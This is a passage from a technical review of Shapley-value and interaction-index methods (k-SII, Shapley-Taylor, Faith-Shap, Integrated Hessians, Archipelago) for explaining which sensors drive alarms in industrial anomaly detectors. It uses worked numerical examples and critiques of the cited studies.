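For example, take two readings with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, each two standard deviations from its mean. The squared distance is about 4.4 if they deviate in the same direction and 40 if they deviate in opposite directions. The usual cutoff for two readings is about 7.4, so only the second case raises an alarm. Each reading contributes 11.1 on its own in both cases. The difference comes from the interaction, which is −17.8 in the first case and 17.8 in the second.

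A detector based on principal component analysis similarly learns a few patterns from normal data, rebuilds each new set of readings from them, and adds up the squared differences. Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, points out that a large difference on one feature may come from abnormal behaviour of another, since every feature helps to rebuild the rest. He took data on 11 properties of cars and set one property of one car at a time to an extreme value. In one trial he changed the weight, but the largest raw error was on engine size. Over 957 trials with maximum values, and again with minimum values, Shapley values identified the altered property more often than the raw errors did. Shapley values, which still give one score per feature, can therefore improve on sorting features by error, at least when only one feature is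 wrong, as in all these trials.

### How Shapley values divide an interaction

The equal split holds for groups of every size. Bordt and von Luxburg show that a Shapley value gives a feature all of its own separate effect, half of each pairwise interaction it belongs to, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. Writing $m(S)$ for the Möbius transform of group $S$, the part of the output that belongs to the group and to none of its subgroups,

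$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

The earlier detector with level L, pump P and flow F shows what this does to a list. Its separate effects are 2 for L, 1 for P and 3 for F. L and P have an interaction of 4, all three together have one of −3, and the remaining pairs have none. The scores are

- L: 2 + 4/2 − 3/3 = 3
- P: 1 + 4/2 − 3/3 = 2
- F: 3 − 3/3 = 2

The pump and the flow reading both score 2. But the flow reading alone would raise the error by 3, while the pump alone would raise it by only 1, and most of the pump's score comes from its combination with the level. An additive detector with separate effects of 3, 2 and 2 would produce the same scores.

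Different models can therefore have identical scores. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals*, compare $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ with $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. If the inputs are independent with mean zero, and each equals 1 in the case being explained, both models output 3 and give every input a score of 1. If $x_2$ then rises to 2, the additive model outputs 4 and the other outputs 5. Someone who used the scores to predict the effect of this intervention would be right about the additive model and wrong about the other.

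The division also lets opposite effects cancel. Kumar and colleagues describe an admissions model, $g + d - 2gd$, in which $g$ is 1 for women and −1 for men, and $d$ is 1 for one department and −1 for the other. The model admits applicants with a positive result. In the department where $d = 1$, it rejects a woman, who gets 0, and admits a man, who gets 2. Yet the woman's gender and department both have Shapley values of 0, because each raises the output by 1 when added first and lowers it by 1 when added second.

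A less extreme case occurs in a decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the hour and a light sensor. At hour 10 with a light reading of 320, the average prediction is 0.24. The light reading alone raises it to 0.40. When the hour is already known, the same reading lowers the prediction from 0.25 to 0.01. The light sensor's score is the average of +0.16 and −0.24, or −0.04, so the sensor appears nearly irrelevant even though it changes the prediction considerably whether it is added before or after the hour.

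A feature's interactions with different partners can also cancel out in its score. Suppose a detector's error rises by 6 when the level is high, rises by another 4 if a valve is also open, and falls by 4 if the valve is open and the pressure is high. When all three conditions hold, the error rises by 6 in total, and the scores are 8 for the level, −2 for the pressure and 2 − 2 = 0 for the valve. An operator working down the list of scores would never reach the valve, although its position determines how much the level adds and whether the pressure has any effect.

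Oh tested how common such differences are in random forests fitted to four datasets: insurance charges, wine quality, house prices and bicycle hire. He labelled each feature in each prediction by how the other features change its effect. They may, for example, leave it the same, amplify it, make it redundant, switch it off or reverse it. Among pairs of labelled entries whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10 per cent, 45 to 57 per cent had different labels, depending on the dataset. Alcohol content had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 in two wines, but almost all of its effect was its own in one wine, while other features amplified it in the other.

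Oh also estimated that interactions made up 42 to 79 per cent of the explained effect across six datasets and six types of model. That range is probably too high, because Oh averaged absolute differences over individual background samples, and notes that features that act additively can appear to interact in such samples. The figures show that equal scores often hide different roles, but none of the data came from an industrial plant, so we can't infer how often this happens in SWaT.

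### SHAP includes interactions without showing them

The formula above shows that SHAP scores include every interaction in full, although people often say that SHAP ignores interactions. SHAP divides each interaction among the features involved and doesn't list it separately. In diagnosis, the devices in an AND alarm therefore each appear in the SHAP list with half of the joint effect. Interaction indices give the joint effect its own entry.

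Methods based on small changes to the input can miss a joint cause altogether. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if two readings both exceed 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and both readings are 1. Changing either reading slightly doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero, and so is the slope of any linear model fitted to slightly altered copies of the input. With a reference of (0, 0), both Shapley values are 1/2. Bordt and von Luxburg emphasise that Shapley values for a given value function depend on the input being explained and not on how the model behaves in its immediate neighbourhood, so they are not a local approximation.

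The gradient of a smooth function does depend on interactions, but in a different way. If a model multiplies two inputs that both equal 1, the gradient times the input is 1 for each. Each input thus gets the whole interaction, and the scores sum to 2 although the output is 1. For the two meters with deviations of 3 and −3, the gradient is 12 for meter 1 and −12 for meter 2. Multiplying by the deviations gives 36 for each meter, twice the Shapley values. For any anomaly score made only of squares and products of deviations, with zero as the reference, gradient times input is always twice the Shapley value, so both methods rank the devices identically. This agreement no longer holds when the detector contains thresholds or other strong nonlinearities, as neural networks usually do.

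A local linear fit to small, symmetric changes around the same point would also have slopes of about 12 and −12. Near that point, the anomaly score rises by about 12 for each unit increase in meter 1 and falls by about 12 for each unit increase in meter 2. The fit has no term for how a change in one meter alters the slope of the other, so this part of the interaction ends up in the fitting error.

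Because the methods treat the same interaction differently, they often rank the features differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Interactions are only one possible reason for this disagreement, since the methods also use different reference values and altered inputs.

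### When a list of devices is enough

Defenders of single scores can reply that the scores are exact when a model has no interactions, and that a shortlist of devices is often all an operator needs. The first point follows from Bordt and von Luxburg's proof that an additive model has no interactions under marginal replacement. Since there is no joint effect to divide among features, each Shapley value is the value of that feature's own function minus the function's average, even if the function is curved. They also trained an additive model on travel data and ran KernelSHAP with its default settings. For the feature they plotted, the estimated scores lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

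Their experiments also suggest that additive models, which have no interactions, can be practical. On four datasets, these models performed fairly well against boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, although a model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate on the more complex data. A nearest-neighbour classifier had very strong interactions but tended to be less accurate than the additive model. A detector may therefore be complex without its interactions being useful.

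A similar result holds for locating faulty sensors. Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, let $v(S)$ be the logarithm of how much more likely the readings in $S$ are under an anomaly than under normal operation. If the sensors are independent, these logarithms add up, so a sensor contributes the same amount to every coalition. Its Shapley value then equals the result of testing it alone. The Shapley value hides nothing in this case, but testing one sensor at a time has the same error rate and takes far less computation.

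A richer method may add little for an operator who only wants to know which devices to inspect. Oh replaced the highest-ranked features with background values and measured how much the prediction changed. On the wine data, the average change in probability was 0.155 with the SHAP ranking and 0.146 with his own ranking, which includes each feature's full interaction effect. On the insurance data, the average changes were $8,027 with SHAP and $8,113 with his ranking. Random rankings produced changes of 0.097 and $5,075. Oh concludes that his method is useful for describing how features act rather than for ranking them better.

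This reply is persuasive for many alarms, but an operator cannot inspect a device that cancellation has removed from the list. The exactness proof also does not apply to a detector that squares the difference between coupled readings, because squaring creates interactions even if every earlier step is linear.

Dependence between sensors causes a further difficulty, because one sensor's score can reflect another's reading. Fang and Blum study cases with two correlated sensors where only the first can be anomalous, yet the first sensor's Shapley value also depends on the second's reading. This can help, because the second sensor serves as a check on the first. They prove that when the correlation is close to 1, a test based on this Shapley value makes fewer errors than a test of the first sensor alone.

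They also wrongly conclude that the Shapley test is the worse one when the correlation is close to −1. Reversing the sign of the second sensor's scale turns a correlation of −0.9 into 0.9 without changing any value of $v$, so the test must perform equally well in both cases. The error comes from their proof, which assumes that a coefficient is positive even though it is negative when the correlation is negative.

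The influence of a second sensor is harmful when that sensor is faulty. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) used a simpler, suboptimal detector and made only the second of two dependent sensors anomalous. In some cases, the probability that the Shapley test wrongly flagged the first sensor approached one as the anomaly grew. Testing the first sensor alone kept that probability reasonably small.

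An interaction between the two flow meters can produce such an error. Suppose meter 1 is off by 1, an ordinary fluctuation, and meter 2 is off by −100. Meter 1 then gets a score of 1 × 101 = 101, compared with 1 when meter 2 is normal. The increase of 100 is meter 1's half of the interaction. If the operator flags every device whose score exceeds a fixed limit, meter 1 may well be among them. In a ranked list, meter 2 would still come first, with a score of 10,100. The harm therefore depends on whether the operator ranks the devices or judges each one by its own score. How well such rankings work on recorded attacks is an empirical question.

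### Measuring what the scores leave out

Kumar and colleagues propose reporting a Shapley residual beside each score, as a warning of how much of the score depends on other features. To construct it, they place every coalition at a corner of a cube with one dimension per feature. Each edge connects two coalitions that differ by one feature and is labelled with the change in $v$ when that feature is added.

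For feature $i$, they keep the changes on the edges where $i$ joins and set all others to zero. If $i$ acts independently of the rest, these edge values are the differences of some function on the corners, which rises by the same amount whenever $i$ joins and otherwise stays constant. If $i$ interacts, no function fits them all. Kumar and colleagues therefore find the best fit by least squares. With $\nabla$ for the differences along edges, $\nabla_i v$ for the edge values they kept, and $v_i$ for the fitted function, the residual is

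$$r_i = \nabla_i v - \nabla v_i$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is exactly the fitted function's value at the full coalition minus its value at the empty coalition, so the same calculation gives both the score and its residual. All residuals are zero if and only if the feature effects are purely additive.

With two features, the length of the residual is half the absolute value of the interaction. It is 0 for both devices in the additive alarm and 1/2 in the AND and OR alarms. A nonzero length shows that the devices interact but doesn't distinguish an AND from an OR. In the office example, the light sensor has a score of −0.04 and a residual of length 0.20, a clear sign that the low score does not mean a small effect. For the meters with deviations of 3 and 3, both scores are 0 and both residuals have length 9.

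The residual of a group of features shows whether the group interacts with features outside it. In the model $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, the residual of $x_1$ is zero and those of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are not. But the residual of the pair $x_2$ and $x_3$ together is zero, so they interact only with each other. A plant engineer could use this to check whether a suspected pair of devices also interacts with a third. Under conditional replacement, a nonzero residual, like a nonzero interaction, can also result from dependence in the data.

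The main obstacle is the amount of computation. The exact calculation needs the value of every coalition, which Kumar and colleagues consider practical for at most 20 to 30 features. SWaT and WADI each have far more. Kumar and colleagues also leave open whether people can use residuals to make better decisions, and warn that users may misread residuals, just as they misread Shapley values.

A check that needs fewer evaluations is to compare the effect of inserting each feature alone with the effect of removing it from the full set. With a single reference, this takes 104 evaluations for SWaT's 51 signals: the empty and full coalitions, and two more for each signal. A difference between the two effects means there is an interaction, but equal effects do not rule one out. In the example with the level, valve and pressure, neither inserting the valve alone nor removing it changes anything, because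 its interactions of 4 and −4 cancel, as they do in its Shapley value.

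## How are interactions measured?

A pair's interaction can change with the context, so a method that reports one number per pair has to average over contexts. If the explanation covers only pairs, the method must also allocate the effects of larger groups. An interaction index is a rule for doing both. Several indices are in use, and they can give the same interaction opposite signs.

The differences are easy to calculate for an invented alarm that monitors four devices and outputs 1 if all four are abnormal and 0 otherwise. A coalition is the set of devices that stay abnormal while the others return to normal, so $v$ is 1 for the full coalition and 0 for the other 15. Each device's Shapley value is 1/4. Suppose the operator wants an explanation of order 2, with a score for each of the four devices and each of the six pairs.

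### The Möbius transform

The Möbius transform, $m(S) = \Delta_S(\emptyset)$, preserves every value of $v$, because each coalition's value is the sum of $m$ over its subgroups. In the four-device alarm, $m$ is 1 for the group of four and 0 for every other group, which matches how an engineer would describe the alarm.

If an explanation may contain a score for every possible group, there is little left to argue about. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, prove that only the Möbius transform then has these four properties:

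- the scores add up to the change in output from the reference to the observed input;
- a group scores zero if it contains a feature that the model does not use;
- a group scores zero if its features have no effect while all others are at their reference values;
- adding a function in which a group scores zero does not change that group's score.

The drawback is length, since the number of groups doubles with every device. An explanation of order 2 scores only single devices and pairs, so it has to divide the four-device alarm's whole effect of 1 among them. The indices below differ in how they divide it. They are all linear, so the scores for any detector are the sum of the scores for its separate Möbius terms. An index is therefore fully determined by how it treats alarms that need two devices, three, four and so on.

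### The Shapley interaction index and k-SII

Grabisch and Roubens extended the Shapley value to groups in 1999. Their Shapley interaction index is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-|S|)!}{(d-|S|+1)!}\, \Delta_S(T)$$

With these weights, the index is the average derivative of $S$ over all orders of the remaining features and a single player that merges the members of $S$. In each order, the features before the merged player are the context for the derivative. For a pair in the four-device alarm, the derivative is 1 if the other two devices are already abnormal and 0 otherwise. The merged pair comes last in a third of the orders, so its index is 1/3.

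This index satisfies a recursion in which the index of devices 1 and 2 equals device 1's Shapley value when device 2 is fixed at its observed value, minus device 1's Shapley value when device 2 is fixed at its reference value. When device 2 is fixed at its observed value, which is abnormal, the alarm depends on the other three devices, and each has a Shapley value of 1/3. When device 2 is fixed at its reference value, which is normal, the alarm cannot occur, and those Shapley values are 0. The index is therefore again 1/3.

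The index does not preserve the total. The four Shapley values already add up to 1, and the six pairs add another 2. The correction known as k-SII, which Bordt and von Luxburg call n-Shapley values, keeps the index at the highest order and adjusts the lower ones. At order 2, the scores are

$$\Phi_{ij} = I(\{i,j\}), \qquad \Phi_i = \phi_i - \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j \neq i} I(\{i,j\})$$

Each device gives back half of every pair score it belongs to. In the four-device alarm, the single score is 1/4 − ½ × 3 × 1/3 = −1/4. The total is 4 × (−1/4) + 6 × 1/3 = 1, as it should be. For any order $k$, the single and group scores follow from those of the order below:

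$$\Phi^k_S = \Phi^{k-1}_S + B_{k-|S|} \sum_{\substack{K \subseteq N \setminus S \\ |K| = k-|S|}} I(S \cup K) \quad \text{for } |S| < k$$

The Bernoulli numbers ($B_1 = -1/2$, $B_2 = 1/6$, $B_3 = 0$ and so on) keep the total correct at every order. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) note in *TN-SHAP-G* that k-SII follows directly from the Shapley interaction index, so the correction requires no further runs of the model.

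The pairwise case is better known as SHAP interaction values. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) arranges them in a matrix and splits each pair's interaction equally between two cells. For the four-device alarm, the matrix would have −1/4 in each diagonal cell and 1/6 in every other cell. Anyone comparing this matrix with another program's list of pairs needs to add each pair's two cells first.

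### Shapley-Taylor

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, build the correct total into the index itself. For an explanation of order $k$, their scores are

$$\Phi_S = \begin{cases} m(S) & \text{if } |S| < k \\[4pt] \dfrac{k}{d} \displaystyle\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \binom{d-1}{|T|}^{-1} \Delta_S(T) & \text{if } |S| = k \end{cases}$$

At order 2, a device's single score is the effect of inserting it alone, which is 0 in the four-device alarm. A pair's score is its average derivative over random orders of all the features, with each derivative taken in the context of the features that come before both members of the pair. In the alarm, the derivative is 1 for the pair in the last two places and 0 for every other pair. Each of the six pairs is equally likely to be last, so each scores 1/6, and the pair scores sum to 1 without a correction.

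The effect of a group larger than $k$ therefore goes entirely to groups of size $k$. This is the index's defining property, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call interaction distribution. The index is named after the Taylor series, which expresses a function's value at one point in terms of its derivatives at another, plus a remainder. Here the scores below order $k$ are derivatives at the empty coalition, and the scores of order $k$ divide up the remainder.

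### Faith-Shap

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extend the weighted regression behind KernelSHAP. They keep its weights, written $\mu(S)$ here, but add a term for every group up to order $k$:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{S} \mu(S) \Bigl( v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\, |T| \le k} \Phi_T \Bigr)^2$$

The fit must still match the empty and full coalitions exactly, so the scores add up to the correct total. Among explanations of order $k$ that meet this condition, Faith-Shap is by definition the most faithful under these weights.

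The four-device alarm is small enough to solve by hand. The devices are interchangeable, so they share one single score $a$ and one pair score $b$. The explanation predicts an output of $a$ for one abnormal device, $2a + b$ for two, $3a + 3b$ for three and $4a + 6b$ for four. The last must equal 1, and the others should be close to 0. The coalitions of sizes 1, 2 and 3 have combined weights of 1, 3/4 and 1, so the quantity to minimise is

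$$a^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}(2a+b)^2 + (3a+3b)^2 \quad \text{with } b = \frac{1-4a}{6}$$

Substituting for $b$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $\tfrac{20}{3}a + \tfrac{4}{3} = 0$. Each single score is therefore −1/5 and each pair score is 3/10, so the total is 4 × (−1/5) + 6 × 3/10 = 1.

### Why the three explanations disagree

| Index | Single score | Pair score | Four singles | Six pairs | Total |
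|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | −1/4 | 1/3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | −4/5 | 9/5 | 1 |

All three pair scores are weighted averages of the same derivatives. With four devices, a pair's context can contain none, one or both of the other two, and the indices weight these cases differently:

| Index | Neither other device | One of them | Both |
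|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap | 3/10 | 2/5 | 3/10 |

In the four-device alarm, the pair's derivative is 1 when both other devices are abnormal and 0 otherwise, so the last column gives the pair scores. For an alarm that any one of the four devices can raise, the derivative is −1 in the empty context and 0 elsewhere, so the pair scores are the negatives of the first column. Shapley-Taylor thus gives the weakest interaction when all four devices are necessary and the strongest when any one is enough.

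The gap grows with the size of the group. If an alarm needs ten devices, k-SII gives each pair 1/9 and each device −2/5, so the pairs sum to 5 and the devices to −4. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/45 and each device 0. Faith-Shap falls between them, at about 0.055 per pair and −0.145 per device. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticize the Shapley interaction index for inflating pair scores in this way, since they sum to half the number of devices when the true effect is 1.

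Another way to compare the indices is to add up the scores for smaller coalitions and see what output each explanation predicts:

| Abnormal devices | Actual output | Shapley values only | k-SII | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted squared error | | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

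Adding pairs reduces the error by two thirds or more with every index, but none of the predictions is correct when three devices are abnormal. Faith-Shap has the smallest error because the last row uses Faith-Shap's own weights. The error for k-SII is almost as small because, as Muschalik and colleagues note, its pairwise version also minimises a weighted error, with slightly different weights. The two indices give identical scores at order 2 if no interaction involves more than three features.

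### What a negative single score means

In the four-device alarm, making another device abnormal never lowers the output, so a single score of −1/4 does not mean that the device makes an alarm less likely. The k-SII pair scores add up to 2, so the single scores must add up to −1 to correct the total to 1. In Faith-Shap, negative single scores offset positive pair scores, which keeps the predictions for two and three devices near zero.

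A device can get a negative score even if it raises the output on its own. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$, with every input at 1 and every reference at 0. They mistakenly give the k-SII single score as $1 - c/3$. The k-SII formula gives $1 - c/6$, which is the value needed for the scores to add up to the total change in output, $3 + c$. With $c = 12$, each single score is −1 and each pair score is 6, although every input adds at least 1 to any coalition it joins.

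Shapley-Taylor avoids this problem at order 2 and above because its score for a single feature is always the effect of inserting that feature alone. In k-SII and Faith-Shap, a single feature's score has this meaning only if the explanation's order is high enough to include every interaction in $v$.

Pair scores can mislead in the same way. In the four-device alarm, the k-SII pair score is 1/3 at order 2, −1/6 at order 3 and 0 at order 4. The Faith-Shap scores at those orders are 3/10, −1/5 and 0. An operator needs to know the order of the explanation and whether larger interactions exist before concluding from a negative pair score that two devices duplicate each other.

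### Friedman's H-statistic

The indices so far explain one alarm. The H-statistic, from Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, instead measures how much two features interact across a whole dataset. It uses partial dependence, the model's average output when one or two features have fixed values and the others vary as they do in the data. This is the marginal value function of those features. With $P_{jk}$, $P_j$ and $P_k$ for the partial dependence of the pair and of each feature, all shifted to have an average of zero, the statistic is

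$$H^2_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i \bigl[P_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik}) - P_j(x_{ij}) - P_k(x_{ik})\bigr]^2}{\sum_i P_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik})^2}$$

The sums run over the rows of the dataset. Apart from a constant that comes from the shifting, the bracketed term is the pairwise interaction in row $i$ with all other features set to reference values drawn from the data. $H^2$ is 0 if the two features' effects add up and 1 if their joint effect consists entirely of interaction.

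$H^2$ depends on the data as well as the model. If each device in the four-device alarm is abnormal one time in ten, independently of the others, $H^2$ is 0.82 for every pair. For the same detector, it is 0.33 if each device is abnormal half the time. Because $H^2$ is computed over the whole dataset, it also cannot show whether a pair interacted in the alarm the operator is looking at.

The main weakness of the H-statistic is that it divides by the variance of the pair's joint effect. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports a simulation with ten inputs in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact. For boosted trees fitted to these data, the H-statistic missed that pair and ranked $x_8$ with $x_9$ and $x_7$ with $x_{10}$ highest, although none of those four inputs appears in the true formula. This is probably because the numerator and denominator are both tiny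 when two features hardly affect the model, so their ratio can still be large. If the joint effect has a variance of 0.001 and half of it is interaction, $H^2$ is 0.5. An important pair with a variance of 10, of which 2 is interaction, gets only 0.2.

This result comes from one simulation in a paper that promotes a rival measure. Friedman and Popescu also suggested a safeguard, which *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes for the version of the statistic that compares one feature with all the others. The analyst fits the same kind of model to many artificial datasets without interactions and calculates the statistic for each one. A value from the real data counts as evidence of an interaction only if it is unusually high compared with the values from the artificial datasets.

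### Integrated Hessians

Every index based on coalitions considers just two values of each feature, the reference and the observed one. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, use the values in between as well. They build on Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that moves all features together in a straight line from the reference $x'$ to the input $x$, averages each feature's gradient along the way and multiplies it by the feature's total change. Applying the same calculation to feature $i$'s score shows how much feature $j$ contributed to that score:

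$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

The second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, which is why the method is called Integrated Hessians. A pair's full interaction is $\Gamma_{ij} + \Gamma_{ji}$, and a similar formula gives each feature's own effect $\Gamma_{ii}$. All the terms add up to the change in output.

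Janizek and colleagues illustrate Integrated Hessians with a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. The output is 0 whether both inputs are on or both are off, and Integrated Gradients give identical scores in these two cases. Integrated Hessians give a negative interaction when both are on. The second derivative at that input would miss this interaction because the function is flat there.

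Using intermediate values also lets a method distinguish between the members of a group. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of $x_1^{100}x_2$, with both inputs at 2 and both reference values at 0. Shapley values split the output equally between the inputs, but Integrated Gradients assign 100/101 of it to $x_1$ because the output is far more sensitive to $x_1$ along the path from the reference values to the inputs.

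Integrated Hessians move part of a pure interaction into the scores of the individual inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that for the product $x_1x_2$, the pair gets only half of the output and each input gets a quarter. In the earlier example of two flow meters with deviations of 3 and −3, the anomaly score of 36 consists of 9 from each meter and 18 from their interaction. Integrated Hessians would report 13.5 for each meter and 9 for the pair. To fix this, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose assigning the Möbius terms for single features and pairs first and using Integrated Hessians only for what remains.

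A more basic problem arises in neural networks that use ReLU, a common activation function that outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. These networks consist of linear pieces, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth curve, SoftPlus, after training. The explanation then describes a slightly different network, and its interactions depend on how smooth the curve is. *SmoothHess* (2023) tested a six-layer network on data with different interactions at different distances from one point. Second derivatives after the SoftPlus replacement did not recover these interactions, but a method that smooths the network with random noise did. The target function had jumps that no such network can learn exactly, so the interactions in the data only approximated those in the network.

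Janizek and colleagues tested their own method, Integrated Hessians, against existing ones on a network trained on ten features with 20 interacting pairs. They removed the pairs that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how fast the error grew. In the text, they report that Integrated Hessians beat every existing method on all five types of interaction. In the chart caption for one type, however, they make an exception for a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, which was much slower to compute. The test therefore supports Integrated Hessians mainly as a faster alternative for smooth networks.

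### Archipelago

Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu introduced in 2020, first searches for groups that interact and then gives each group one score. For each pair, it checks two contexts: the empty one, and the one in which all other features have their observed values. With $h_i$ for the distance between feature $i$'s observed and reference values, the strength of a pair is

$$\omega_{ij} = \frac{1}{2} \left[ \left( \frac{\Delta_{ij}(\emptyset)}{h_i h_j} \right)^2 + \left( \frac{\Delta_{ij}(N \setminus \{i,j\})}{h_i h_j} \right)^2 \right]$$

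The method keeps the strongest pairs and merges any that share a feature. It scores each resulting group $G$ by $v(G) - v(\emptyset)$, the effect of inserting the whole group.

In the four-device alarm, if each $h_i$ is 1, every pair of devices has a derivative of 0 in the first context and 1 in the second, so all six pairs have a strength of 1/2. The pairs merge into one group of four with a score of 1. This single entry describes the alarm exactly, which no explanation of order 2 can do.

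The merging step is also the method's weakness in a coupled plant. Suppose a detector compares three flow meters along a pipe by adding up the squared differences between neighbours, $(x_1 - x_2)^2 + (x_2 - x_3)^2$. Meters 1 and 3 do not interact, but both interact with meter 2, so Archipelago can put all three in one group. In a longer chain, the group might cover most of a treatment stage and leave the operator with little idea where to look. Archipelago also checks only two contexts, so it can miss a pair that interacts only when a third device is abnormal and a fourth is normal.

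### Is one index the right one?

Only one rule for scoring individual features satisfies Shapley's four properties, but many rules satisfy them once pairs are scored too. Each interaction index therefore needs a further axiom, and critics can question the choice of axiom.

| Index | What it preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | Shapley values as single scores; the recursion from single scores to pairs | The correct total |
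| k-SII | The correct total; the Shapley interaction index at the highest order | The recursion between its own single and pair scores |
| Shapley-Taylor | The correct total; Möbius values below the highest order | A close fit to coalitions of intermediate size |
| Faith-Shap | The correct total; the best weighted fit | The recursion; Möbius values below the highest order |

Tsai and colleagues consider the recursion and interaction distribution conditions less natural than Shapley's own. Their example against Shapley-Taylor has eleven people sharing a task. One person alone produces nothing, and a larger group produces one unit per person minus 0.2 for every pair, since some pairs do not cooperate. Five people produce 3 units, but all eleven produce 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. Shapley-Taylor gives every person and every pair a score of 0, as if no group of any size produced anything. Faith-Shap gives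 0.95 per person and −0.191 per pair, close to the 1 and −0.2 used in the example. The k-SII scores, which Tsai and colleagues do not report, would be 0.5 and −0.1.

A voting rule supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose an alarm goes off if at least two of three sensors read high, and all three do. Shapley-Taylor gives each sensor 0 and each pair 1/3, which reflects that no sensor can raise the alarm alone. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0, a result that Dhamdhere and colleagues call unexpected. k-SII and Faith-Shap also give each pair 0, and they give each sensor 1/3, so their scores don't distinguish the voting rule from an additive detector. Faith-Shap still has a smaller weighted error than Shapley-Taylor. It predicts 1/3 for one high sensor and 2/3 for two, where the true outputs are 0 and 1. Shapley-Taylor is right for one sensor but predicts only 1/3 for two. The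 index with the best average fit can therefore hide the logic that an engineer would want to see.

Claims that one interaction index is more natural than another have little empirical support. Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide between fever and cough a 60-point rise in disease risk that occurred only when both symptoms were present. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches Shapley values. But participants could not assign points to the combination, so the study does not show which interaction index people would prefer.

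Sarpong and Commey argue that there is usually no point in asking which attribution method is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn reach a similar conclusion for interactions and recommend choosing a method by its purpose, which is reasonable advice for a plant. Faith-Shap suits an engineer who wants to predict the detector's output after some devices return to normal, and Shapley-Taylor suits one who wants to know what each device would do alone. The Shapley interaction index measures how much one device changes another's Shapley value.

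The choice of index also matters less when the explanation's order is high enough. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give the same scores if the model has no interactions above the chosen order and the value function uses marginal replacement. With conditional replacement, the features must also be independent. For example, the squared Mahalanobis distance has only pairwise interactions when the means serve as reference values, so all three indices give it the same pair scores. If k-SII and Shapley-Taylor disagree at order 2, $v$ must contain an interaction of three or more features, though agreement does not rule one out.

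Another response is to stop requiring the scores to add up to the output, and to report that part of it remains unexplained. Zhang and colleagues divide a model into a part that readable terms can express and a remainder, and aim to represent the first part accurately. Tsai and colleagues call the best fit with equal weight on all coalitions the Faith-Banzhaf index. For the four-device alarm, which has 16 coalitions, the order-2 fit has a baseline of 3/16, a score of −1/4 for each device and a score of 1/4 for each pair. Its prediction for the full alarm is 11/16 instead of 1. The operator can see from the missing 5/16 that devices and pairs do not account for everything, which an exact total can hide.

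The axioms of any interaction index guarantee properties of $v$, but not necessarily of the detector. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that with conditional replacement, Shapley-Taylor, like the Shapley value, can give a nonzero score to a sensor that the detector ignores.

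## Can interactions be estimated with dozens of signals?

SWaT's 51 signals form 1,275 pairs, 20,825 triples, 249,900 groups of four and 2^51 coalitions. A detector that took one millisecond per coalition would need about 71,000 years to evaluate them all. The exact formulas for the interaction indices use every coalition, so researchers can only estimate the indices for a whole plant. Each estimator reduces the computation by assuming something about the detector, and it fails when that assumption is wrong.

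With 51 signals, computing every pair's interaction while all other signals stay at their reference values takes only 1,327 coalitions: the empty one, the 51 single signals and the 1,275 pairs. An alarm that needs four devices would show no pairwise interaction in this one context, so an estimator has to try larger coalitions too. Under marginal replacement, each coalition also takes many runs of the detector, one for every set of reference values in the average.

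### Grouping the readings in a window

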